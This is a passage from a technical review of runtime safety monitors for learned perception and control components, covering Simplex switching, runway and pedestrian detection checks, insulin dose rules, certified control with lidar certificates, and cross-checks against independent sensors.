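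Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at a rate a. Its state is recoverable if its distance d from the obstacle is at least the braking distance:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, its state is still admissible because it has not hit anything, but the state is no longer recoverable. Suppose the decision module runs ten times a second and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Within one cycle, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 34.3 metres to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch to the safety controller at about 36.4 metres. With only one check per second, it would have to switch at 65.6 metres, and the safety controller would intervene far more often than necessary.

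Winther and Fredriksen therefore say the key question for this design is how fast the system can change state. If the state changes slowly, the monitor can let a command take effect, watch the result and intervene at the last possible moment, which gives the learned controller the most freedom. However, slow systems can be hard to correct in time. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so a patient's blood sugar may be normal now and still be heading toward a dangerous level.

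According to Winther and Fredriksen, developers who rely on Simplex for safety must prove that the monitor will hand over control before the system becomes unsafe, that the safety controller can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the safety controller to fail. The third requirement is easy to underestimate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the safety guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module. Developers have less to prove if the plant already has an independent protection system, as nuclear power plants do, because the monitor then only has to keep the AI from triggering that system too often.

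The safety controller can be very simple. In the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses as an example, it is a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Calculating the recoverable set is usually harder. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing most of the calculation before the flight. Tables would store every movement the aircraft could make over the next 5 to 20 seconds, for each range of speed and acceleration. In flight, the monitor would look up the possible movements, add them to the current position and check whether the resulting region touches a forbidden zone or an obstacle such as an electricity pole. The tables deliberately overestimate the region so that it includes every possible path.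 The overestimate grows with time, which limits how far ahead the monitor can usefully check. The proposal does not cover other aircraft that nobody can control or predict.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does not require the backup safety controller to be verified in advance. The system checks the controller's commands during operation instead, so even a neural network can act as the backup. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft, and the design provably prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), designs of this type check whole sequences of commands and use a stored safe sequence if a check takes too long.

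For a landing aircraft, the recoverable states are those from which it can still climb away safely. The decision module needs the aircraft's position to apply this criterion. If that position comes from the runway detector, a misplaced box gives both the decision module and the controllers the wrong position. Ferreira and colleagues observe that conventional safety monitors often assume that the estimated state is correct. Simplex can therefore stop a bad command computed from a correct position, but it offers little protection when the position is wrong.

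### Size, movement and consistency over time

Monitors for perception results check for signs that a result cannot be right. Some of these signs are visible in a single image. A runway seen from the approach has a limited range of shapes, so the monitor can reject a bounding box that is much too wide for its height. It can also reject a box that lies in the sky. Developers can write these limits by hand or derive them from data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that learns which box sizes are normal in each part of the image.

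Other signs of error come from physics. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second moves 3.5 metres between frames if the camera takes 20 frames per second. If the aircraft positions calculated from two successive boxes are 150 metres apart, at least one of the boxes is wrong. The size of the box should also change predictably. One nautical mile from the runway, the aircraft covers nearly 4 per cent of the remaining distance each second, so the runway should appear about 4 per cent wider each second. A box that doubles in width in one second has probably jumped to something else.

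Consistency checks over longer periods look for flicker, in which an object keeps appearing and disappearing, and for labels that change, such as from car to lorry and back. They can ignore single errors, which Kaakai and Raffi consider rarely dangerous, and raise an alarm only when the problem persists. But if the runway monitor waits for ten bad frames, the aircraft travels another 35 metres. Dario and colleagues note that consistency checks tend to be highly specific to one application and to require expert knowledge of it, so developers can seldom reuse them.

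All these checks can miss an error that is plausible and stable. Suppose a taxiway runs parallel to the runway, 150 metres to one side, and the network draws its box around the taxiway from the first image onwards. The box has a reasonable shape, grows at the right rate and never jumps. The landing system calculates that the aircraft is 150 metres off course. At 3 nautical miles, this is a lateral angle of only 1.5 degrees, well within the 4 degrees that the approach cone allows. If the aircraft stayed on its correct path, the angle would exceed the limit at about 1.2 nautical miles. But the landing system will steer to remove the apparent offset, so the aircraft lines up with the taxiway and the calculated angle shrinks towards zero, moving further within the monitor's limit as the aircraft approaches the wrong surface. It is disputed how much output criteria can detect without knowledge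 of the input, but detecting this error, at least, seems to require comparing the box with something else.

### Confidence thresholds

Most detectors already contain a simple output monitor, because they suppress results whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Dario and colleagues chose the runway detector's threshold of 0.695 because it gave the best F₁ score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

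where P is the share of reported boxes that are correct and R is the share of runways that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together. For two boxes of equal size, this permits a sideways shift of about 18 per cent of their width.

F₁ treats a false box and a missed runway as equally bad, which is convenient for comparing detectors but has little to do with safety. An aircraft that can go around is better off with no box than with a wrong one, so a higher threshold might suit it. In a car, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than detecting one who isn't there, which favours a lower threshold.

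The larger problem is that networks can be confidently wrong, and the softmax formula shows one reason. It turns the raw score zᵢ of each class into

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores are 5 for "runway" and 1 for "taxiway", the confidence in "runway" is 0.98. Raw scores of −3 and −7 also give 0.98, because the confidence depends only on the difference between them. A ploughed field that resembles neither class could therefore receive the same confidence as a perfect runway. Energy scores, one of the alternatives that Ferreira and colleagues list, use the raw scores without normalising them, so they differ between these two cases. Another approach is to run several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measure how far the answers agree. This takes more computing time, which a system that must react quickly may not have.

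According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods based on confidence scores have shown promise in detecting unfamiliar images and attacks, but they seem to perform worse at detecting the model's actual errors. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) explain in *Outside the Box* that ordinary networks are not trained to become less confident when their input is new.

### Internal values and the box method

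Like an output monitor, an internal-state monitor judges how the component has handled a particular input. Henzinger and colleagues introduced the box method, which records the range of each internal value when the component answers correctly and rejects an answer if any value falls outside its range. The "box" is this set of ranges, not the box around the runway.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network with two values in the monitored layer. Five correctly classified training examples of one class give the pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the first value ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. When the network later assigns a new input to this class, the monitor compares its two values with these ranges.

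| New pair | First value within 0 to 0.04 | Second value within 0.27 to 0.39 | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.35) | yes | yes | accepts |
| (0.03, 0.48) | yes | no | rejects |
| (0.20, 0.36) | no | yes | rejects |
| (0.04, 0.39) | yes | yes | accepts |

The last pair shows a weakness of the box, which accepts it even though no training example combined the highest first value with the highest second value. In a layer with hundreds of values, combinations absent from the training examples make up most of the box. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the training examples into clusters and draw a smaller box around each, which improved precision substantially. If the monitor raises too many false alarms for values just outside the boxes, developers can enlarge the boxes, at the risk of accepting more errors.

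The method accepts every example the developers used to build the boxes. A value outside every box means the network is processing the input in a way they did not record, which may indicate an error or too few examples. The answer can still be wrong when the value falls inside a box. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a more specific test, which discards a prediction if the internal values lack the features that the network's final stage relies on.

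Dario and colleagues applied the box method to the runway detector. For each correct detection on the training images, they took the values from the network's last layer before the output. They divided these values into clusters and built a box for each cluster. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the ordinary test images. The monitor caught about a fifth of these errors, or 4.0 per cent of all images, and wrongly rejected another 6.6 per cent. The two input monitors caught a similar number of errors but wrongly rejected 15 to 16 per cent of all images.

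The advantage disappeared when the researchers degraded the images. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images and the internal-state monitor caught only 4.7 per cent. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. It is therefore best placed behind an input monitor that removes badly degraded images.

### Objects the detector misses

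If a detector reports a pedestrian who does not exist, the monitor can check the size, position, movement and confidence of the box. If the detector misses a real pedestrian, there is no box to check, and an empty result is normal because most stretches of road have no pedestrian on them. A collision monitor that relies on the detector will then calculate that the road is clear and let the car continue.

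The runway detector is an exception because its operating domain guarantees exactly one fully visible runway. An empty result is therefore a sign of failure in itself, and the monitor can simply require exactly one box.

On a road, checking that outputs are consistent over time can help if the detector has already found the object once. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead of an automated vehicle. A tracker, which remembers earlier detections, loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, these 14 misses would last 1.4 seconds. A monitor could raise an alarm after the first few misses, because cars do not suddenly disappear. If the detector has never found the stopped car, the monitor has no earlier detection to compare with the empty result.

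Researchers have therefore trained monitors that use the network's internal values to detect when it has probably missed something. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) did this for two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on two driving-image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K. They labelled an image as an error if the detector had missed at least one road user, then trained a small network to predict the label. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

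| Detector and images | Confidence scores | Last internal layer | Several internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Internal values clearly helped on KITTI, but on BDD100K, which is larger and more varied, they added very little beyond the confidence scores. A better area under the curve does not guarantee a safer monitor at the chosen alarm limit. With DETR on KITTI, the monitor that used several layers missed 21 per cent of the error images, while the one that used only the last layer missed 6 per cent. The most useful layers also differed between the two datasets, so developers probably have to choose them again for each application.

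Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, published in March, bring in a second source of information. Their monitor watches YOLOv8, a widely used detector, for missed people. It also passes each image through DINO, a general-purpose vision model that learned from images without labels. Two further networks convert YOLOv8's internal values and DINO's description of the image into lists of 64 numbers, u and w. The monitor then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

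$$s = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The researchers trained these further networks to produce a high s when YOLOv8 had found everyone in the image and a low s when it had missed anyone. The monitor rejects an image if s is below 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always score far lower, so the researchers expect an input that confuses either model to cause an alarm by default.

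The main test used 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of them. The researchers set the alarm limit so that the monitor would reject 5 per cent of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent of the people. With three conventional novelty detectors, the figure was 65.1 to 65.5 per cent, hardly better than with no monitor, but these detectors had no examples of failures to learn from. A monitor that learned from the same failures but used only DINO reached 69.1 per cent. When the researchers kept both sources but replaced the comparison of directions with an ordinary classifier, the figure was 83.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining the two sources and training on known failures.

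The 84.5 per cent leaves out everyone in the rejected images, so a monitor can raise this figure by rejecting crowded scenes, where a detector is likely to miss someone. The figure also does not show how many images the monitor rejected, which in a car would determine how often the fallback took over. Even in the accepted images, YOLOv8 missed more than one person in seven.

The benefit was also smaller under unfamiliar conditions. On pictures with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six unusual kinds of image, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent on average. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for novel conditions as well, which contradicts its results. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that running a second large model adds considerable delay, and that an attack might deceive both models. They suggest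 checking only every few frames, which would save computing time but delay some alarms.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that needs much less computation. It checks a detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, by summarising the detector's internal values in each frame and looking for patterns over several frames. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. Another monitor, based on the detector's highest confidence score, did worse than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.436. This is probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

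Using several frames instead of one raised the area under the curve from 0.686 to 0.704. To catch 95 per cent of the frames with errors, the best version also had to reject 76 per cent of the frames without errors. With a looser limit, it caught only half the frames with errors and rejected 24 per cent of those without. The test contained 5,101 frames without errors, recorded at two per second, so even the looser limit would produce a false alarm about every two and a half seconds of driving. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a low-cost supervisory signal and do not claim that it can assure safety on its own.

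## Whether safe outputs can be defined without understanding the input

A box around a parallel taxiway can pass every check on its shape and movement, because an identical box would be correct if a runway lay there instead. The taxiway is one case of a general argument against output monitors:

1. Whether an output is safe depends on the situation as well as on the output.
2. A monitor that looks only at the output gives the same verdict on the same output in every situation.
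3. To avoid rejecting correct outputs, the monitor must accept every output that is correct in some permitted situation.
4. It therefore also accepts that output in situations where it is wrong.

The output "no pedestrian ahead" is the clearest example of one that can't be judged safe without understanding the input. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian, and its only mistakes are five missed pedestrians. It outputs "no pedestrian ahead" 9,905 times and is right 9,900 times. A monitor that receives only this output can either accept it every time, including the five errors, or reject it every time, including the 9,900 correct results.

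The argument can be stated with sets. Let W be the set of permitted situations and Y the set of possible outputs. The relation S contains the pair (w, y) if output y is safe in situation w. For a perception result, "safe" means accurate enough to act on. An output criterion is then a set A of accepted outputs, and two other sets limit what it can achieve:

$$Y_{some} = \{\,y \in Y : (w,y) \in S \text{ for some } w \in W\,\}$$

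$$Y_{all} = \{\,y \in Y : (w,y) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W\,\}$$

To avoid rejecting any safe output, a monitor's set of accepted outputs, A, must contain all of Y_some, the outputs that are safe in at least one situation. To avoid accepting any unsafe output, A must also lie within Y_all, the outputs that are safe in every situation. A single set can meet both requirements only if Y_some and Y_all are equal, so that any output that is safe in one situation is safe in all of them. In that case, the component would not need its input to be safe.

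Few real monitors look at the output alone, however. Most also use some measurement m(w) of the situation, such as the vehicle's speed, and can apply a different set A(z) for each measured value z. To exclude every unsafe output, that set has to satisfy

$$A(z) \subseteq \{\,y \in Y : (w,y) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W \text{ with } m(w)=z\,\}$$

The monitor can therefore work with an incomplete understanding of the situation, provided it has enough information that at least one useful output is safe in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Most replies to the argument propose simple ways to get that information.

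### An insulin dose

For example, a learned controller might read a glucose sensor and propose 5 units of insulin. That dose is right if the patient's glucose is high, at 250 milligrams per decilitre, but dangerous if it is very low, at 50. The controller can propose the wrong dose because it miscalculates or because the sensor reading is wrong.

| Check | Glucose 250, sensor reads 250 | Glucose 50, sensor reads 50, controller miscalculates | Glucose 50, sensor reads 250 |
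|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor: reading between 40 and 400 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Output monitor: at most 10 units | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Output monitor: no insulin if the sensor reads below 70 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Independent channel: no insulin if a separate blood test reads below 70 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The 10-unit cap uses no information about the patient, so it gives the same result in all three cases. The rule based on the controller's own sensor catches the miscalculation, but when the sensor wrongly reads 250, the rule applies the limit for a patient with high glucose and the dose passes. Only the separate blood test catches both errors, assuming it is accurate and recent.

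### The emergency-braking dilemma

Ferreira and colleagues' emergency-braking example has the same structure. If a pedestrian and a moving vehicle give the same laser signal, stopping is the only response that is safe in both situations.

Camera pixels differ between the two situations, but a rule based on pixels would have to state which combinations of values make up a pedestrian, and nobody can write that rule. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers should monitor the learned component itself, through its inputs, internal values or outputs, but this approach faces the same difficulty with "no pedestrian ahead".

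Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic. They think lidar or radar with simple rules is enough for collision avoidance, and would keep AI for functions such as adaptive cruise control. For lane keeping, they suggest a cable in the road that sensors on the car can detect. A few lines of ordinary code can then replace image recognition, which solves the problem where somebody is willing to install the cable.

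Part of this disagreement is about what the braking system is for. A last-resort brake can treat all solid objects alike, because hitting any of them is bad. A system that brakes early and gently has to predict what the object will do, so it needs to identify it.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe the dilemma in *Certified Control* as a conflict between three demands. A monitor should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can meet only two of these demands. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be tolerant and sensitive, but it is too complex to verify.

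### Fixed limits and history

Some outputs are wrong in every permitted situation, so a monitor can reject them without ever blocking a correct output. Jackson and colleagues mention "reasonableness monitors", which reject nonsensical perceptions such as a mailbox crossing the street. A dose cap works the same way.

Goodloe describes another property that engineers can state without saying what an image shows. A classifier N is locally robust at an image x₀ if small changes to the image do not change its label:

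$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x)=N(x_0)$$

Here δ limits the size of the change. The property is precise enough for automated tools to check, but it does not establish that the original label was right. A network that labels every image "runway" satisfies it. Goodloe hopes topology, the mathematics of shape, will reveal further properties in large data sets that a correct network must respect, though he regards this as basic research.

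Past observations can also narrow down the possible situations, for example when a stopped car suddenly vanishes from the detector's results, but they do not help when a child steps out from behind a parked van.

Earlier scans can also help identify objects. Richmond (2020), in the MIT thesis *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that a falling rock and a paper bag may look alike in one lidar scan, but over several scans the rock keeps its shape and falls fast while the bag flutters. Richmond's monitor doesn't store earlier scans because it must stay simple enough to verify.

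### Deriving rules from hazard analysis

Many wrong outputs are harmless. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a missed pedestrian with a tree that a detector mistakes for a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour. They cite Dreossi and colleagues, who found that an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance. Salay and colleagues' method, Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis, traces each kind of misclassification to the action it would cause and rates the severity.

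In the set notation, such an analysis adds pairs to S, because an output that is wrong but harmless counts as safe. The car in the Simplex example needed 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but from 5 m/s it would need only 2.1 metres. At the lower speed, a monitor can ignore the detector's failure to see a pedestrian 30 metres away, and it needs only the car's speed to apply that rule. It still cannot tell whether the detector has missed someone 2 metres away. Hazard analysis therefore reduces the number of errors that matter but does not show whether one has occurred. Ferreira and colleagues consider the approach promising but found nobody who had used it to build monitors for learned components.

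For commands, the method is further developed. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, derive rules for insulin controllers. They divide the patient's possible states into safe, hazardous and possibly hazardous ones. From a possibly hazardous state, at least one command leads back to safety, and without it the patient will reach a hazardous state. The procedure has four steps:

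1. Analysts and clinicians list the accidents and hazards that the monitor should prevent.
2. Analysts choose the measurable quantities related to those hazards, including rates of change, and divide their values into ranges.
3. A program lists every combination of ranges and commands.
4. Analysts or simulations identify the combinations that could lead to a hazard.

Each dangerous combination becomes a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time:

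$$G_{[t_0,t_e]}\,(\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_m \Rightarrow \neg u)$$

This means that from t₀ to t_e, the controller must not issue command u while conditions φ₁ to φ_m all hold. For instance, φ₁ might be "glucose is below β₁", φ₂ might be "glucose is falling faster than β₂", and u might be "increase the insulin". A second set of rules specifies which command should replace u.

The analysts can learn the thresholds β from simulations, without knowing them in advance. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into simulated controllers and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. An optimiser then chose thresholds for each patient that covered these runs as tightly as possible, because looser thresholds would also cover many harmless doses and cause false alarms.

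The researchers tested the monitor in simulation with two controllers and 20 patient profiles. They report that it predicted hazards better than several alternatives, improving the average F₁ score by up to 1.4 times. They also report that 54 per cent of its attempts to prevent a hazard succeeded, so the rules were evidently better at detecting dangerous commands than at correcting them in time.

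Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor data are free of faults or protected by other methods, so their monitor corresponds to the third row of the insulin table. This assumption is reasonable for catching faults and attacks in the controller, but strong for systems that depend on learned perception. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that perception errors and incomplete observation can undermine the assumptions of a safety argument before any explicit safety violation occurs.

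### Safe default actions

If one action is safe in every situation, the monitor can fall back on it whenever the safety of an output is uncertain. Winther and Fredriksen give the examples of railway signals that switch to "stop" when certain failures occur and protection systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. With such a default, a false alarm wastes time and money but does not endanger anyone, so the monitor's rules can be strict.

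Road vehicles often lack a default of this kind, because emergency braking and handing over to the driver can both be dangerous.

Even with a perfect default, the monitor still has to decide when to use it. A train that always stops is safe but useless, so something has to establish when it may proceed. With the default, though, the monitor no longer has to show that an output is wrong, because it can stop the vehicle unless proceeding has been shown to be safe.

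### Certified control

In certified control, Jackson and colleagues put that burden on the learned system. They rely on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is correct. The car's main controller may use neural networks or any other method to find evidence that its proposed action is safe. The monitor only checks the evidence, in five steps:

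1. The sensor adds a digital signature to its readings, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
2. The controller interprets the readings and proposes an action, such as driving on.
3. The controller assembles a certificate, which contains the action, a selection of signed readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and applies tests that engineers have chosen in advance.
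5. If the certificate passes, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

In the main example, the controller must show that no obstacle is within the car's stopping distance. Each lidar point is direct physical evidence of a clear path, because the laser beam must have travelled unobstructed from the sensor to where it was reflected. The monitor checks that all the points in the certificate lie at or beyond the stopping distance, that they span the full width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between them do not exceed a set size.

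The proof that these checks are sufficient is short. Let x₀ to xₙ₋₁ be the horizontal positions of the points in one row, and δ the largest permitted gap. If

$$|x_0-\text{left}|\le\delta,\qquad |x_{n-1}-\text{right}|\le\delta,\qquad |x_i-x_{i+1}|\le\delta \text{ for every } i$$

then any stretch of the lane wider than δ contains at least one point. With a δ of 20 centimetres, an obstacle 30 centimetres wide must block at least one of the listed beams, provided that it is also tall enough to reach a row of points. The blocked beam would give a point that is too close, and the certificate would fail the distance check. If the controller left that point out, the gap would be too wide. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated theorem prover to check the statement about gaps for up to about 100 points.

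This solves the problem with "no pedestrian ahead" for any pedestrian larger than the permitted gaps. Unlike an ordinary detector's empty result, a certificate must contain evidence that the space is empty, and accurate readings can't provide that evidence when someone is standing there.

Dividing the work between the controller and the monitor is useful in snow. A conventional monitor that brakes only when a tenth of the lidar points are close could miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer of them, while a much lower limit could make the car brake for snowflakes. In certified control, the controller classifies points as snow and leaves them out. The monitor does not need to check how the controller classified them, because the remaining points must still cover the lane.

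The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the controller removed the confetti points and the monitor correctly accepted the certificate. They then altered the controller so that it also wrongly removed thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The missing points left a gap, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The two tests show that the monitor can accept the removal of simulated snow and detect the removal of thin obstacles in these conditions, but they do not measure its error rates.

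The verified monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the controller that produces the certificate. That ratio is almost 70 to 1, but 2,064 of the 2,162 lines belong to general-purpose libraries. Counting them seems fair, because a conventional monitor that used the same libraries to filter out snow would need them verified too. Checking is also fast. Richmond reports that the controller reduced more than 25,000 lidar points to about 70, which the monitor checked in 0.6 milliseconds, while the lidar produced a new scan every 50 milliseconds.

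The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed the permitted gaps in both width and height. A tall, thin pole may escape detection, and so may a parking barrier that lies between two rows of lidar points. The certificate also does not identify objects, so the monitor stops the car for a paper bag just as it does for a rock. In this respect the emergency-braking dilemma remains. A controller fault can also cause unnecessary stops, because the car cannot proceed without a valid certificate, even on an empty road.

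### What certified control assumes about the sensors

Jackson and colleagues remove perception from the part of the system that engineers must trust, but not the sensors or actuators. A signature proves that a reading came from the sensor unaltered, but not that the reading is correct. A faulty lidar that reported distant points while facing a wall would still produce a valid certificate, much as the faulty glucose sensor led the monitor to accept a dangerous dose. Richmond explicitly excludes physical attacks, such as reflective surfaces placed on the road to mislead the laser.

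The model car did not yet sign its lidar readings. In separate timing tests, a simple shared-secret scheme took 1.4 milliseconds to sign and verify 100 points, while a common public-key method took about half a second, which is too slow for driving. The stopping distance is another input that must be correct. The car could not measure its speed accurately enough, so the team assumed it was always travelling at its maximum speed.

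Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could use an additional sensor of its own. The controller would then indicate which part of the scene to check, and the monitor would still not need to interpret all of it.

*Planning to Stop* (2026) applies the same separation of proposing and checking to robot motion, and uses braking as a safe way to abandon a plan. Its guarantee also depends on conditions the certificate does not cover, such as the controller carrying out the certified motion correctly.

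### Lane markings and railway signs

A certificate is harder to design for a lane than for empty space, because a lane is a convention rather than a physical fact. In a second system by Jackson and colleagues, the certificate contains the camera image and the controller's estimate of the two lane boundaries. The monitor checks that the boundaries are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway. It then uses simple image processing to check that the image has bright lines or edges at those positions.

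The team tried this on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The monitor caught several incorrect lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct detections when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the team considers too slow for a production car.

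Both checks can fail if something merely looks like a lane. Jackson and colleagues describe a Tesla that almost hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a reflection along the barrier for a lane marking. They therefore designed a third certificate, which adds lidar points to show that the markings lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor rejected the lines even though they looked plausible in the camera image. However, engineers also have to trust the unverified controller's calculation of where the ground is, which was unreliable on steep or uneven roads.

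In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) extend the method to recognising objects. They use three German railway signs, one meaning "stop" and two that allow a train to pass. Each sign contains a pair of similar shapes at an angle of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. The monitor takes the part of the image that the detector labelled as a sign, looks for two separate outlines of similar size and direction, and checks their angle with a tolerance of 18 degrees. The researchers tested it with three sizes of the YOLOv8 detector on 28,283 artificial images containing 43,638 signs.

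| Detector | False detections without monitor | False detections with monitor | Correct detections without monitor | Correct detections with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The monitor removed almost every false detection, but also 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones. The result qualifies Goodloe's point that no monitor can check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Railway signs are easier to check because people designed them to differ in simple ways. The test also favoured the monitor, since the researchers made the images by altering a few sign pictures and pasting them onto railway scenes.

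The detectors had already missed 39 to 48 per cent of the signs, and the monitor cannot recover those because it checks only what the detector reports. Losing a sign matters most when it is a "stop" sign. The train can wait if the monitor wrongly rejects a sign that allows it to pass, but the monitor creates a danger if it wrongly rejects a "stop" sign and the system then ignores that sign. To avoid this, the system would have to stop the train whenever the monitor rejects a sign.

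### Where the argument holds

The argument against output monitors is valid for any monitor that sees only the output. If a monitor also has other information, the strength of the argument depends on what the monitor has to establish from that information.

| Function | What the monitor has to establish | Is a simple check available? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an aircraft inside a permitted zone | the aircraft's position | yes, if the position measurement is reliable |
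| Setting an insulin dose | the patient's glucose and how it is changing | yes for miscalculations, but not for faulty readings |
| Driving on along a lane | that the space ahead is empty | yes, for obstacles above a minimum size |
| Recognising a railway sign | the shape and angle of the sign | yes for signs that the detector reports, but not for missed ones |
| Stopping for pedestrians but only slowing for vehicles | what the object is | none so far |

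The argument is weakest for control functions whose relevant state is a few measured numbers. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers already know how to build such systems conventionally, so they can write precise rules for a learned version. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for neural controllers, with a satellite rendezvous as its case study. The monitor calculates which states the system could soon reach and checks that a mathematical safety condition still holds in those states, so that a fail-safe can act before the system leaves the certified region.

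The argument is strongest where safety depends on the meaning of an image and nobody can describe that meaning in simple terms. Certified control does not remove this limit, because it needs evidence that a simple program can check. Jackson and colleagues also assume that engineers can justify the controller's decisions with a logical safety case. That assumption is doubtful for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

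The runway detector is a favourable case. Its output depends on what the image shows, but a monitor can check the bounding box against the runway's known position without recognising the runway in the image.

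## Comparing the output with independent sensors

Input and output monitors mostly reuse information that the learned component already had. An independent sensor adds a new measurement, so it can reveal a confident mistake on a familiar input. For example, the runway detector might draw a box around a parallel taxiway on a clear day. The image is ordinary and the box has a sensible shape, but satellite positioning and a stored map place the runway 150 metres to one side of the box. The monitor can use this discrepancy to reject the box, even if the cause of the network's error is unknown.

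Process plants have long used the same principle. In a chemical plant, the control system typically reads one pressure sensor and adjusts the valves, while a separate protective system reads its own sensor and shuts the process down if the pressure exceeds a fixed limit. If the controller's sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller may keep heating a vessel that is close to bursting. The protective system can still stop the process because it uses its own sensor.

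Unlike a pressure limit, a camera image needs interpretation, and Dario and colleagues note that computer vision often has no simple alternative to a neural network. Finding a runway is an exception because the runway doesn't move and a map can show where it is.

### Predicting where the runway should appear

The comparison has five steps:

1. GPS supplies the aircraft's position and inertial sensors supply its attitude.
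2. The monitor looks up the coordinates of the runway's four corners in a database.
3. It converts each corner into a position relative to the camera, X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead.
4. It projects each corner into the image.
5. It measures how far the prediction lies from the network's box, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit.

For a simple camera with a focal length of f pixels, the projected point lies u pixels to the right of the image centre and v pixels below it:

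$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

The limit has to allow for errors in both channels. In the simplest version, the monitor compares one number, the horizontal position of the middle of the runway's near end. It calculates this position from the map and takes the middle of the box's lower edge as the network's answer. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation σ follows from

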